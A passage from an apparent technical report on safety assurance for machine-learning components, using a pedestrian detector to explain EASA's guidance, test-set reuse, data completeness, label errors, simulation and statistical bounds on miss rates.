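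Some of the training records cover networks that will never be installed. EASA asks how much the result changes when the team alters the training data slightly or starts from different random weights. Suppose that two companies each train a detector five times. The first company's networks miss between 0.07% and 0.09% of encounters. The second company's miss between 0.05% and 0.6%, and it installs the best one. That network has the lowest measured miss rate, but the 0.05% is more likely to be partly luck, and retraining will probably produce a worse network. The test report for the installed network doesn't show either problem.

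### Why a failed test can use up the test set

If the trained model does badly on the test set, the team goes back to correct the data or the training. EASA warns that this "may invalidate the test data set", in which case the team has to create a new one. This is expensive, but the old set can be invalid even when its images are still good photographs of pedestrians, because the team has learned something from them.

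Suppose the detector fails in 200 rare situations, such as a person carrying a ladder or a person behind a bus-stop advertisement, and each makes up one encounter in 100,000. Together they make up 0.2% of encounters, twice the error limit. A test set of 1,000 encounters will contain about two of them. The team looks at the two misses, collects training images of people with ladders and people behind advertisements, and retrains the detector. The new version misses nobody on the same test set.

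The measured miss rate has fallen from 0.2% to zero, but the true rate has fallen only to 0.198%, because 198 of the 200 situations that cause misses remain. On 1,000 new encounters, the detector would again miss about two. The team repaired the detector honestly, but the old test set can no longer measure its miss rate, because they fixed exactly the failures that happened to be in it.

This can happen even if nobody looks at the images. If ten versions of the detector each miss 0.2% of encounters, independently of one another, each has about a 14% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 encounters, and the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 77%. A team that tests all ten and keeps the best will therefore usually have a perfect report for a detector that misses people at twice the permitted rate. Real versions share training data and tend to miss the same people, which makes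 the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

EASA writes "may" because whether the team can still use the test set depends on what prompted the change. If an audit finds wrong labels in the training data before anyone has run the test, the team can retrain and use the test set as planned. The useful record is therefore a log of each run on the test set, what the team learned from it, and what they changed afterwards, because a test report alone doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

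### Why the converted model needs its own tests

Engineers train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small processor. They remove the parts needed only for training, translate the file into another format, and often store the weights less precisely. The toy detector from the discussion of code coverage shows how this can change an answer. Suppose that training gave it

score = 0.83x₁ − 0.46x₂ − 0.20,

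and that it reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. For an image with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.8, the score is 0.013, so it reports one. If the car's processor stores weights to one decimal place, the formula becomes

score = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.2,

and the score for the same image is −0.04. The pedestrian has disappeared.

Rounding makes no difference to most images, because they score far above or below zero. It changes the answer for borderline images, which are more likely to show somebody at dusk or half hidden by a car. Average agreement between the two versions is therefore a poor guide to the converted network's error rate. Suppose the laboratory network misses 8 of 10,000 encounters, and the converted network misses those 8 and 4 more. The two agree on 99.96% of encounters, but the miss rate has risen from 0.08% to 0.12%, over the limit of 0.1%. EASA requires the applicant to state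 in advance how far the outputs may differ. For this detector, a permitted disagreement of 0.1% of encounters would be as large as the whole error limit.

Processing speed also affects safety. If the car's processor can handle only half of the camera's frames, the detector has five chances to detect each pedestrian instead of ten. The detector that missed every pedestrian in half of the frames at random would then miss 3% of encounters instead of 0.1%, even with the same weights. EASA therefore includes worst-case execution time among the requirements on the implementation. It also notes that its hardware guidance does not yet account for the particular characteristics of graphics processors, which run many networks.

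The applicant therefore repeats much of the verification. It runs the converted model on the test set again, explains any difference from the first result, and rechecks stability and robustness. Reusing the test set does no harm here as long as nobody retrains the model in response, since the aim is to compare two versions of one model. The applicant then tests the component on the target hardware, and afterwards with its real sensors and neighbouring systems connected. This last test can reveal a difference between the car's camera and the one that took the training images, which testing on stored images would not.

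### Checking the checks

EASA calls a step near the end of the W "verification of verification". In this step, the applicant confirms that the tests covered all requirements, reconsiders whether it described the operating conditions correctly, and checks again that the data sets match those conditions. EASA says the applicant need not wait until the end to begin this step.

Part of this step serves the same purpose as code coverage in ordinary software. A single input exercises nearly all of a neural network, so EASA measures coverage over the operating conditions instead, and asks for an evaluation that covers all pairs of their parameters. If the carmaker describes the conditions with ten parameters, such as light, rain and the pedestrian's posture, and divides each into four ranges, there are about a million possible combinations, far too many to test. But there are only 720 pairs of ranges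 from different parameters, and each test encounter covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen encounters could cover them all.

A detector could pass a test suite of only a few dozen encounters and still fail on people crouching in the rain at dusk, because that failure depends on a combination of three parameters: posture, weather and lighting. This kind of coverage shows which conditions the team has tested, and the number of tests in each condition determines how likely they were to reveal a failure there.

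The objectives for this step don't require different people to carry it out. EASA covers independence under quality assurance, and the degree required depends on the application. A reviewer of an assurance case should therefore ask who did the checking, since a team that overlooked scooter riders when writing the requirements is likely to overlook them again when reconsidering them.

### Where the aviation rules stand

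None of this is binding law yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

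In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Much of the detail on acceptable methods is still missing. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. To help fill this gap, EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), on practical methods for judging data, generalisation and robustness.

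The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the FAA settles new questions through issue papers, in which the agency and one applicant agree on what evidence will satisfy the existing rules. The main example is a neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on that basis.

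Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function belongs to level D, near the bottom of aviation's assurance scale, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The network also replaces an algorithm that needs more computing power, so the engineers presumably had a source of correct answers to compare it with, which nobody has for pedestrian detection. EASA will at first accept no ML components at the two highest levels, A and B, where a failure could kill people. It would probably reject an aviation equivalent of the pedestrian detector.

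An AI system that detects other aircraft is a harder case. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought it could be certified early in 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA to give its first formal approvals of AI by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) lists concept papers, proposed rules and research in an account of its AI work for a September 2026 conference, but no certified system. This is only weak evidence that approval was still pending, because the account is not a list of approvals.

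### Meeting objectives or making an argument

European and American engineers have been drafting a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It contains a W-shaped process much like EASA's and covers only the two lower assurance levels, C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that its release was planned for mid-2026, and in February 2026 Werner and colleagues still expected publication that year.

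A developer following this standard or EASA's concept paper shows compliance with a list of activities and objectives. Standards for cars more often require an argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, and the United Nations rules for driverless vehicles are based on a safety case.

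A list of objectives and an assurance case differ in who argues that the evidence is enough. The committee that writes a list of objectives has in effect argued, for every applicant, that a component meeting all of them will be good enough, so the applicant only has to supply the evidence. This is easier to check, and two applicants with similar products should get similar treatment. But the committee cannot know the error limit for a particular detector, and an applicant can meet an objective such as "verify the data" with strong or weak evidence. In an assurance case, the applicant has to explain why its evidence is enough for its own limit, so the result depends more on the applicant's honesty and the reviewer's skill.

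A carmaker can follow the W-shaped process and also build an assurance case. Werner and colleagues treat meeting EASA's objectives as a step towards one, and say the subset of objectives their method covers would not be enough for a complete case. In the five-node case for the pedestrian detector, the records from the W-shaped process would mostly go below the two supporting claims, as reasons to believe the test report and the comparison with city traffic.

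### A sound process and a sound product

The FAA has criticised the draft joint standard for concentrating on the development process instead of the deployed system. This is the main objection to process evidence in general. Signed reviews and labelling logs don't measure how often a detector misses pedestrians, so a team can follow every step, file every record and still produce a detector that misses 1% of them, which might be worse than one from a team that kept no records.

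What the FAA wants instead is evidence about the trained model itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which an applicant would have to set requirements:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- the error to expect when it is in use
- statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
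- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The disagreement with EASA is smaller than it sounds, because most of this evidence has a counterpart in EASA's W-shaped process. There, the applicant also measures performance, stability and robustness twice, and checks that the data are complete. Collins described its training procedure to the FAA. The parties still disagree about how much credit a developer should get for the other records, such as reviews, logs, settings and repeated training runs.

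Defenders of these records can reply that the records make other evidence trustworthy. For example, suppose that half of all detectors submitted for approval are good and half are poor. A good detector passes the test 95% of the time. A poor one passes 5% of the time if its developers ran the test once, and 80% if they kept adjusting the detector against the same test set.

| What the reviewer knows about the test set | Chance that a poor detector passes | Chance that a detector that passed is good |
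|---|---|---|
| The developers used it once | 5% | 95% |
| Nothing, and thinks either equally likely | 42.5% | 69% |
| The developers adjusted the detector against it | 80% | 54% |

A reliable log of test runs can therefore raise the reviewer's confidence in a detector that passed its test from 69% to 95%. Without a test result, the same log leaves confidence at 50%. On these assumptions, the objection and the reply are both right, because the log adds a lot of confidence but only when combined with a test result.

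A process record could raise the 50% by itself only if detectors built in this way turned out better than others and someone had data to show it. Such data hardly exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues give limited operational experience with ML as one reason EASA excludes the most critical uses. Most engineers would reasonably expect careful labelling and reviewed requirements to improve detectors, but nobody can yet say by how much, so an assurance case should not lower the estimated miss rate because of them.

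Product evidence also depends on process records. A test report describes one file of weights and one set of images. To apply it to the detector in the car, a reviewer needs to know that the car contains a faithful conversion of that file and that the images were not used in training. The reviewer can establish the first fairly easily with version numbers and a comparison of outputs. The second is harder because an accurate record can still mislead. EASA's condition for safety-related applications is that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Two video frames of the same pedestrian, taken a tenth of a second apart, are different data points. A team could put one in the training set and the other in the test set, truthfully record that the sets share no data point, and still test the detector on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

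A carmaker that buys a network trained by another firm may have no access to the training data or logs. EASA lets applicants rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives, but if the documentation is inadequate, those objectives apply in full, and the buyer may be unable to meet them. In every case the applicant must assemble its own test set. If the carmaker takes its test photographs after the supplier has finished the network, their dates show that they can't have been in the training data, even without the logs. But the carmaker has no substitute for the missing records of the supplier's training runs, so it would not know whether the network was typical of the supplier's method or the luckiest of many attempts.

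## Evidence about the data

The claim in the five-node case that the test images resemble city streets by day needs evidence, because even images the supplier never saw might all come from one dry summer. The case omits the claim that the labels are correct, which also needs evidence because the people who labelled the images might have overlooked anyone half hidden by a bus stop.

### What the data must be

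Lists of the necessary properties differ. Ashmore and colleagues want data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, give three requirements for test data, which follow from the statistics of random samples: the developers have not used them, they represent the intended use, and their labels are correct. EASA has a longer list that includes the origin, resolution and format of the data. Six properties cover most of this:

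| Property | Question for the pedestrian detector | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the images come from the kind of street, camera and year that the claim covers? | Expert review of the sources |
| Completeness | Do they include every condition in the operational design domain? | Count of images for each combination of conditions |
| Representativeness | Does each condition occur about as often as in city traffic? | Statistical comparison with a survey |
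| Correct labels | Did the labellers mark every pedestrian and nothing else? | Second labelling, or software that flags suspect labels |
| Traceability | Can the team follow each image back to its source? | Repetition of the processing steps from the records |
| Independence | Did the test images, and close copies of them, stay out of development? | Separation by place and date, search for duplicates |

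Relevance is mostly a matter of judgement. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of photographs of German road signs, which are irrelevant to a car for British roads. Data can also become outdated, and EASA asks how confident the applicant is that the data apply to the period of use. Street scenes from 2010, for example, would contain hardly any electric scooters. Another problem is data containing a clue that the system won't have in service. Ashmore and colleagues note that patients in a medical data set who already have a diagnosis may have distinctive identifiers, so a model could score well by reading the identifier. A surprisingly strong correlation between one input and the answer is a warning sign of such a clue.

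Traceability matters most for data from outside the company. An attacker who adds doctored images to a public data set can plant a backdoor that makes the trained network behave as the attacker wants on certain inputs. Ashmore and colleagues knew of no general way to detect this, so the team must rely on trustworthy sources and secure transfer. The simplest way to keep near-identical video frames from undermining the independence of the data sets is to divide the data by whole drives, or by district and date, before anyone selects individual images.

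### Counting the empty cells

EASA suggests checking completeness by counting. The team lists the parameters of the operational design domain and divides each into ranges, which cuts the domain into cells, one for each combination of ranges. It then counts how many encounters fall into each cell. Suppose the carmaker does this for 1,000 test encounters and three parameters:

| Weather and posture | Bright | Overcast | Dusk |
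|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, standing or walking | 412 | 268 | 61 |
| Dry, crouching or seated | 21 | 12 | 2 |
| Rain, standing or walking | 38 | 143 | 39 |
| Rain, crouching or seated | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The set contains nobody crouching or seated in the rain at dusk, so one cell is empty. Counting one parameter at a time would not have revealed this gap, because the set has 39 people crouching or seated, 224 encounters in rain and 102 at dusk. Counting pairs of parameters would not have revealed it either.

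Some empty cells describe combinations that can't occur, and the team can strike those out if it gives a reason. This combination can occur but is rare. If the three conditions occurred independently at the rates in the table, 1,000 encounters would contain 0.9 of this kind on average, and the cell would be empty in about 41% of such samples. A larger random sample would fill it slowly, so the team would do better to go out on wet evenings and photograph volunteers in wheelchairs. The table has one gap if the team considers one encounter per cell enough, but six if it wants thirty.

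Dividing each of k parameters into v ranges gives vᵏ cells. Three parameters with five ranges each give 125 cells, and ten parameters give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A hundred thousand encounters would leave about 99% of those 9,765,625 cells empty even if each fell in a different cell.

Carmakers will not fill ten million cells, so they need an argument for checking fewer. They could merge ranges that make no difference to a camera. They could also extend EASA's check on pairs to all 15,000 combinations of three parameters. The assurance case would then have to claim that no serious detector failure requires four conditions to occur together.

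*Assessing and Remedying Coverage* (2018) instead looks for large patterns that the data set doesn't cover. A pattern fixes some parameters and leaves the others open. If a data set with ten parameters has no crouching people in rain, a single pattern can describe the gap without listing its 390,625 empty cells. The paper also aims to find the smallest set of new data points that would fill all the large gaps, so that the carmaker would know which photographs to take.

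A full grid covers only the parameters that somebody listed. The table has no row for scooter riders, so it could not reveal a lack of them. For images, EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background, and backgrounds can matter. Ashmore and colleagues consider a set of animal photographs incomplete if the type of animal and the background are too closely correlated. They also want data on inputs that faults or attackers might produce. In their example, a cracked lens counts as a fault, but a fly on the lens is part of the operational domain.

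### Completeness against representativeness

In slides for a conference on the MLEAP project, EASA (2024) defines a complete data set as one that sufficiently covers the operational design domain, and a representative data set as one whose key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the actual inputs. The two goals conflict, because a data set that mirrors city traffic contains very few rare cases, and adding more makes it less like city traffic.

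For single parameters such as time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. If a survey finds 5% of encounters at dusk, a representative set of 1,000 should contain about 50, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 15 by chance. The carmaker's set has 102, so it fails the test. The earlier detector that misses 1% of encounters at dusk and 0.05% of the others meets the limit on the street, but it would miss about 0.15% on average on test sets with this much dusk. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the result for each condition by how often the condition occurs in use, but they can't do this for an empty cell because it has no result to weight.

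Images may match the survey in light, rain and posture but still look different from what the car will see, perhaps because they came from a different camera model. EASA and Daedalean therefore discussed a function that returns the probability that a data set comes from the intended domain. This probability has to be high for data sets from the domain and low for others. The team can check this without labelling anything, but it needs examples from outside the domain, which someone also has to think of.

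### What MLEAP tried

The MLEAP researchers found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and chose about 20 to test, according to EASA. They began with simple public data sets and then moved to aviation.

The tabular data came from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid collisions. Its reference is a set of lookup tables, so the researchers already knew that the data were complete. They applied principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into two or three that can be plotted. They expected a complete and representative data set to fill the plot evenly. The ACAS Xu data instead formed regular patterns and were strongly unbalanced, with more entries for the sharper manoeuvres. An uneven plot is therefore poor evidence that data are missing.

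The images showed dents and lightning strikes on aircraft. The researchers compared the original set with an augmented one that added images derived from the originals. The augmented set's plot was denser, which they read as better completeness, but it covered a smaller area, which they read as worse representativeness. A measure of how varied the image content was rose far too much for one type of damage and hardly at all for another. When they recorded which parts of the neural network responded to the images, they saw no difference in trend and concluded that the network had learned nothing from the additions. An applicant could therefore give quite different impressions of the augmented set depending on which result they quoted.

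Counting the test images revealed the most obvious problem, which was that 522 showed dents and only three showed lightning strikes. The project aimed to detect more than 95% of damage correctly, but a model that found only half of all lightning strikes would still have a one-in-eight chance of finding all three in the test set.

The researchers wanted to judge whether a set of speech recordings was complete. They tried four ways of turning the recordings into lists of numbers, hoping that those with similar meanings would get similar numbers. None of the four captured meaning, and the trial produced nothing useful.

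In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. None of the methods they tested isolated even a few of these factors, and all the methods required rigorous expert analysis. This is partly because most of the methods were meant for other purposes. The deeper reason they give is that an objective estimate requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data should contain. A team that already knew this about city streets, for example, would have little need for the estimate.

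They still found the methods useful for organising an assessment, and rejected few of them. In an assurance case, though, the evidence for completeness is then largely an expert's judgement, supported by counts and plots. EASA wants applicants to set requirements in advance for choosing and checking a method, so that they don't pick whichever one makes their data look best.

### What wrong labels hide

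A test compares the detector's output with the labels, which may not match what was on the street. Some labels are wrong because a labeller was careless, and others because the question has no clear answer. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Cleaning the data can also introduce errors. EASA warns about people removing supposed outliers. A pedestrian in carnival costume, for example, could easily be mistaken for an outlier and removed.

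Suppose each label records whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, and 1% of the labels are wrong, but nobody knows which. To keep things simple, apply the limit of 0.1% to all wrong answers, misses and false alarms together. Three detectors might then get these results:

| Detector | Wrong about the street | Disagrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 1% |
| Repeats every mistake of the labellers and makes no others | 1% | 0% |
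| Exactly at the limit, with errors unrelated to the labellers' | 0.1% | 1.098% |

The detector with the perfect score is wrong ten times as often as the limit allows, while the flawless one appears to fail. The last figure comes from

disagreement = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r,

where e is the detector's error rate and r is the share of wrong labels. The two terms are the cases where only the detector is wrong and those where only the label is. If the team knew r exactly, it could solve for e. If it knows only that r is between 0.8% and 1.2%, a disagreement of 1.098% fits any value of e from zero to 0.3%, and more test images with labels of the same quality won't narrow that range. If the detector's errors may be related to the labellers', e could be as high as 2.1%. A test with such labels cannot establish an error rate of 0.1%.

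The team can recheck the labels, starting with the roughly 110 cases in 10,000 where the detector at the limit disagrees with them. This separates the labellers' mistakes from the detector's, but it doesn't find cases that the labellers and the detector both got wrong. Those are likely if the same people labelled the training images. A second labeller helps with careless mistakes. If two people each mislabel 1% of cases independently, both will be wrong about roughly one case in 10,000. But both would still make the same mistake if their instructions had a gap, such as the one about scooter riders.

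Software can reduce the amount of label checking that people have to do. Jöckel and colleagues describe a procedure for traffic-sign images that uses confident learning to find labels that conflict with a trained model's high-confidence predictions. People then check these labels and correct any that are wrong. A later step estimates how many faults remain, so that testers can account for them in the test result.

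The MLEAP researchers tried a tool of this kind, Cleanlab, on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. EASA reports that it flagged 120 suspected labelling errors, or 0.2%, which is twice the detector's error limit even though digits are easy to label. The count depends on the model the tool uses, so the true number could be higher or lower. The tool also flagged 722 near duplicates, which would matter if a team divided the images between training and test sets at random. In these trials, it could check for wrong labels only where the labels were categories. For the aircraft photographs, where the task was to locate damage, EASA gives counts of blurred and duplicate images but not of wrong labels. A pedestrian detector that draws boxes also has to locate objects.

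### Simulated pedestrians

A simulator could fill the empty cell in the carmaker's table overnight. It can also produce situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van, and its labels are correct because the program places each object in the scene. However, using simulated images as evidence depends on a further claim, that the detector will respond to them as it would to real ones.

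Ashmore and colleagues expect evidence that synthetic data suit the real world and not a peculiarity of the simulator, partly because simulation bugs have affected earlier ML systems. They list showing this as an open problem. For example, a simulator might draw falling rain but leave every coat dry. EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a supplement, for instance at the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a high-fidelity model and may be tested entirely on data from that model. This makes sense because the high-fidelity model's outputs are the correct answers for a surrogate, whereas no simulator supplies the correct answers for a real street.

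The carmaker can test how closely the simulation resembles reality by comparing the detector's results on simulated and real images. Suppose the detector misses 5 of 10,000 simulated people crouching in the rain at dusk, and the team manages to photograph 50 real ones. If the detector misses two of the 50, the simulation is almost certainly too easy, because at the simulated miss rate this would happen about three times in 10,000. If it misses none, the team learns much less, because even a detector that missed 5% of such people would have about an 8% chance of detecting all 50.

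The team has plenty of real data for dry weather at noon, so it can check the simulator much more thoroughly in those conditions. It then has to argue that a simulator that is accurate at noon is also accurate on a wet evening, when the team needs simulated data but has the least real data to check them against.

Simulated failures are easier to use than simulated successes. If the detector misses a simulated child beside a van, engineers can set up the same scene with a dummy on a test track and see whether the miss is real. Ruling out a false lead takes them an afternoon. There is no such follow-up for a simulated success, and if it counts towards the miss rate in the test report, any error in the simulator carries over into the evidence. The report should therefore give the results for real and simulated encounters separately.

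## Evidence from test sets

Suppose the carmaker tests its detector on 1,000 recorded encounters, all correctly labelled, and the detector misses nobody. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true miss rate may be higher. To compare the result with the error limit, the carmaker needs to know how high the true rate could be when a test of this size finds no misses.

### A test with no misses

If the detector misses each encounter with probability p, independently of the others, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n encounters without a miss. This probability falls as p rises, and the usual bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

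(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 1,000, p is about 0.3%. Any detector with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result, so the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.3%. This is three times the limit. To support the limit of one in 1,000, it needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

encounters without a miss. A handy approximation is the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/n. The taxi firm, whose limit was one in 10,000, would need about 30,000 encounters.

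The 95% means that a detector at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a detector that passed is good, which also depends on how many poor detectors companies submit.

Even 2,995 encounters are hard to collect. In the invented example, a driver fails to react to a pedestrian in the car's path once in every 10,000 hours of driving, so recording 2,995 such events would take about 30 million hours. The carmaker will have to use occasions when the driver did brake, or stage encounters on a track, and then argue that the camera images look the same as those from encounters where the driver fails to react.

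### Allowing for misses

A good detector will sometimes miss someone in a long test. The exact binomial bound covers this case. If the detector misses k of n encounters, the bound is the value of p at which a result this good or better has a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. With k = 0, the sum has one term and gives the earlier formula. For a limit of 0.1%:

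| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

A detector twice as good as required would fail the shortest test more than half the time. The longer tests are just as likely to reject bad detectors but less likely to reject good ones.

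The carmaker has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 encounters but extends the test after a miss to the length that permits one miss, and then again to the length that permits two, a detector exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of passing at some point instead of 5%.

The bound also matters when a test is failed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.003, which alone does not show how confidently one can say that a program exceeds a limit of 0.001. Three misses in 1,000 encounters and 30 in 10,000 both give this estimate. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.001 would have three or more misses in the first test about 8% of the time, but would have 30 or more in the second less than once in a million times.

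*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies the binomial bound, at 99.99% confidence, to a stop-sign detector that is allowed to miss at most 0.2% of signs. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.2% would miss about 200 signs in 100,000 test images, but a detector must miss fewer than 149 to pass.

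They then tighten the requirement to cover errors that the test can't reveal. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, they assume that every wrong label hides a miss, and the detector must miss fewer than 64. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the conditions that the test represents, they assume that the detector fails in all of them, which lowers the 0.2% to about 0.15%. These are worst cases, but they turn doubts about the data into numbers that a reviewer can dispute. The carmaker's limit is 0.1%, so under the first assumption, a label error rate of 0.1% would use up the whole allowance even if the test showed no misses.

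### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

All of these numbers assume independent trials. A camera taking ten frames a second produces 3,000 frames of one street in five minutes. Suppose these frames show 30 pedestrians, each in 100 frames, and the detector finds every pedestrian in every frame. If the detector always either finds a person in all 100 frames or misses them in all 100, the carmaker has 30 trials without a miss, which support a limit of only 9.5%.

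Frames of the same person usually agree less perfectly than that. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent frames is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same person. Even with ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 frames are worth about 275, enough for a limit of 1.1%. The 30 pedestrians also share a street, an hour and a camera, so they are not 30 independent draws from the city either.

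Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained networks to find cars in the scans of a lidar, a laser sensor, and discarded detections whose uncertainty was above a cut-off. They tested whether a cut-off chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, would keep the share of wrong detections below a limit in another, such as rain. They ran 240 such comparisons on two public data sets, KITTI and nuScenes.

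When Patel and Jung counted each frame as a trial, 168 of the 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one trial. The nuScenes validation data contain 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, and choosing the cut-off for a limit of one in 100 takes at least 299 recordings. Patel and Jung consider the recording the right unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. Even counting recordings may overstate the evidence, since some come from the same vehicle on the same day.

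### The operational profile

A test also needs the right mix of encounters. The operational profile states how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Suppose that the carmaker extends its claim to driving at night, and that the detector misses 2% of encounters on rainy nights and 0.1% at all other times. In a test set with 1% night rain, the expected miss rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%.

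If 10% of encounters in use happen on rainy nights, it is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.29%.

Both figures are correct and describe the same detector. But 0.12% looks only slightly over the limit, as if a little more training might fix it, while 0.29% is almost three times the limit.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example in which a product's test result depends on the proportion of cats and dogs in the test set. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94%, so the product passes, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%, so it fails. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by this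 ratio.

Weighting corrects the average but adds no information about rare conditions. A test of 10,000 encounters with 1% night rain contains 100 on rainy nights, and the detector will miss about two of them. Two misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6.2%. If rainy nights are given a weight of 10%, they alone could contribute 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, six times the limit. The carmaker would do better to record many more rainy nights than the profile requires and reduce their weight afterwards.

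Estimating the miss rate also requires a profile of how often each combination of conditions occurs. Traffic and weather records might show that 30% of encounters happen at night and 15% in rain, but night rain could still make up anywhere from 0% to 15% of encounters, which would put the miss rate anywhere from 0.1% to 0.385%. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers enter the separate frequencies and rules about how they depend on each other, such as rain being more common in some seasons, and the method computes a full profile from these. This takes much less work than estimating the frequency of every combination, but the profile is only as good as the rules. An assurance case should therefore treat the profile as a claim that needs its own evidence.

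### Dividing the inputs into small cells

The night-rain calculation has two categories. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the same sum to a very large number of tiny regions, so that it also takes account of how the classifier behaves close to each data point. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, in four steps:

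1. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells small enough for everything in a cell to have the same correct label. To choose the size, they measure how close together differently labelled data points come.
2. They estimate how often an input in use will fall into each cell. Their method, kernel density estimation, puts a small smooth hill on every recorded data point and adds the hills up.
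3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong. The correct label comes from the recorded data in the cell. If a cell has no data, they take a majority vote of the classifier's own answers, and if it has conflicting labels, they count it as always wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results. They also combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper bound.

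In symbols, the overall error is λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall into cell i and λᵢ is the error rate there. Dong and colleagues tried this on three artificial data sets in which each input is a point on a square:

| Data set | Cells | Error on test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
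| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common, so weighting raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

The weighted estimates are all lower than the test-set error, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, so a gap this large needs explaining. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the robustness of these classifiers. The majority vote may also contribute, because a cell without data counts as free of errors if the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere in it. A reviewer should want this effect ruled out before accepting the lower figure.

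The upper bounds need checking as well. For the main example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This agrees with the formula in the paper only if the numbers listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is closer to 0.9%.

The full method is impossible for photographs because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues instead use a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and examine a random sample of small regions around existing images. They describe the result as a test set enlarged with variations of its own images. It can show that the detector copes with slightly altered versions of known scenes, but it adds no new kinds of scene, such as one with a scooter rider if the original set had none.

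They applied this version to two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Each image contains 196,608 values, which they compressed to eight. They traced how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment, but had no data on human divers' performance from which to set a safety target. The second was a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs.

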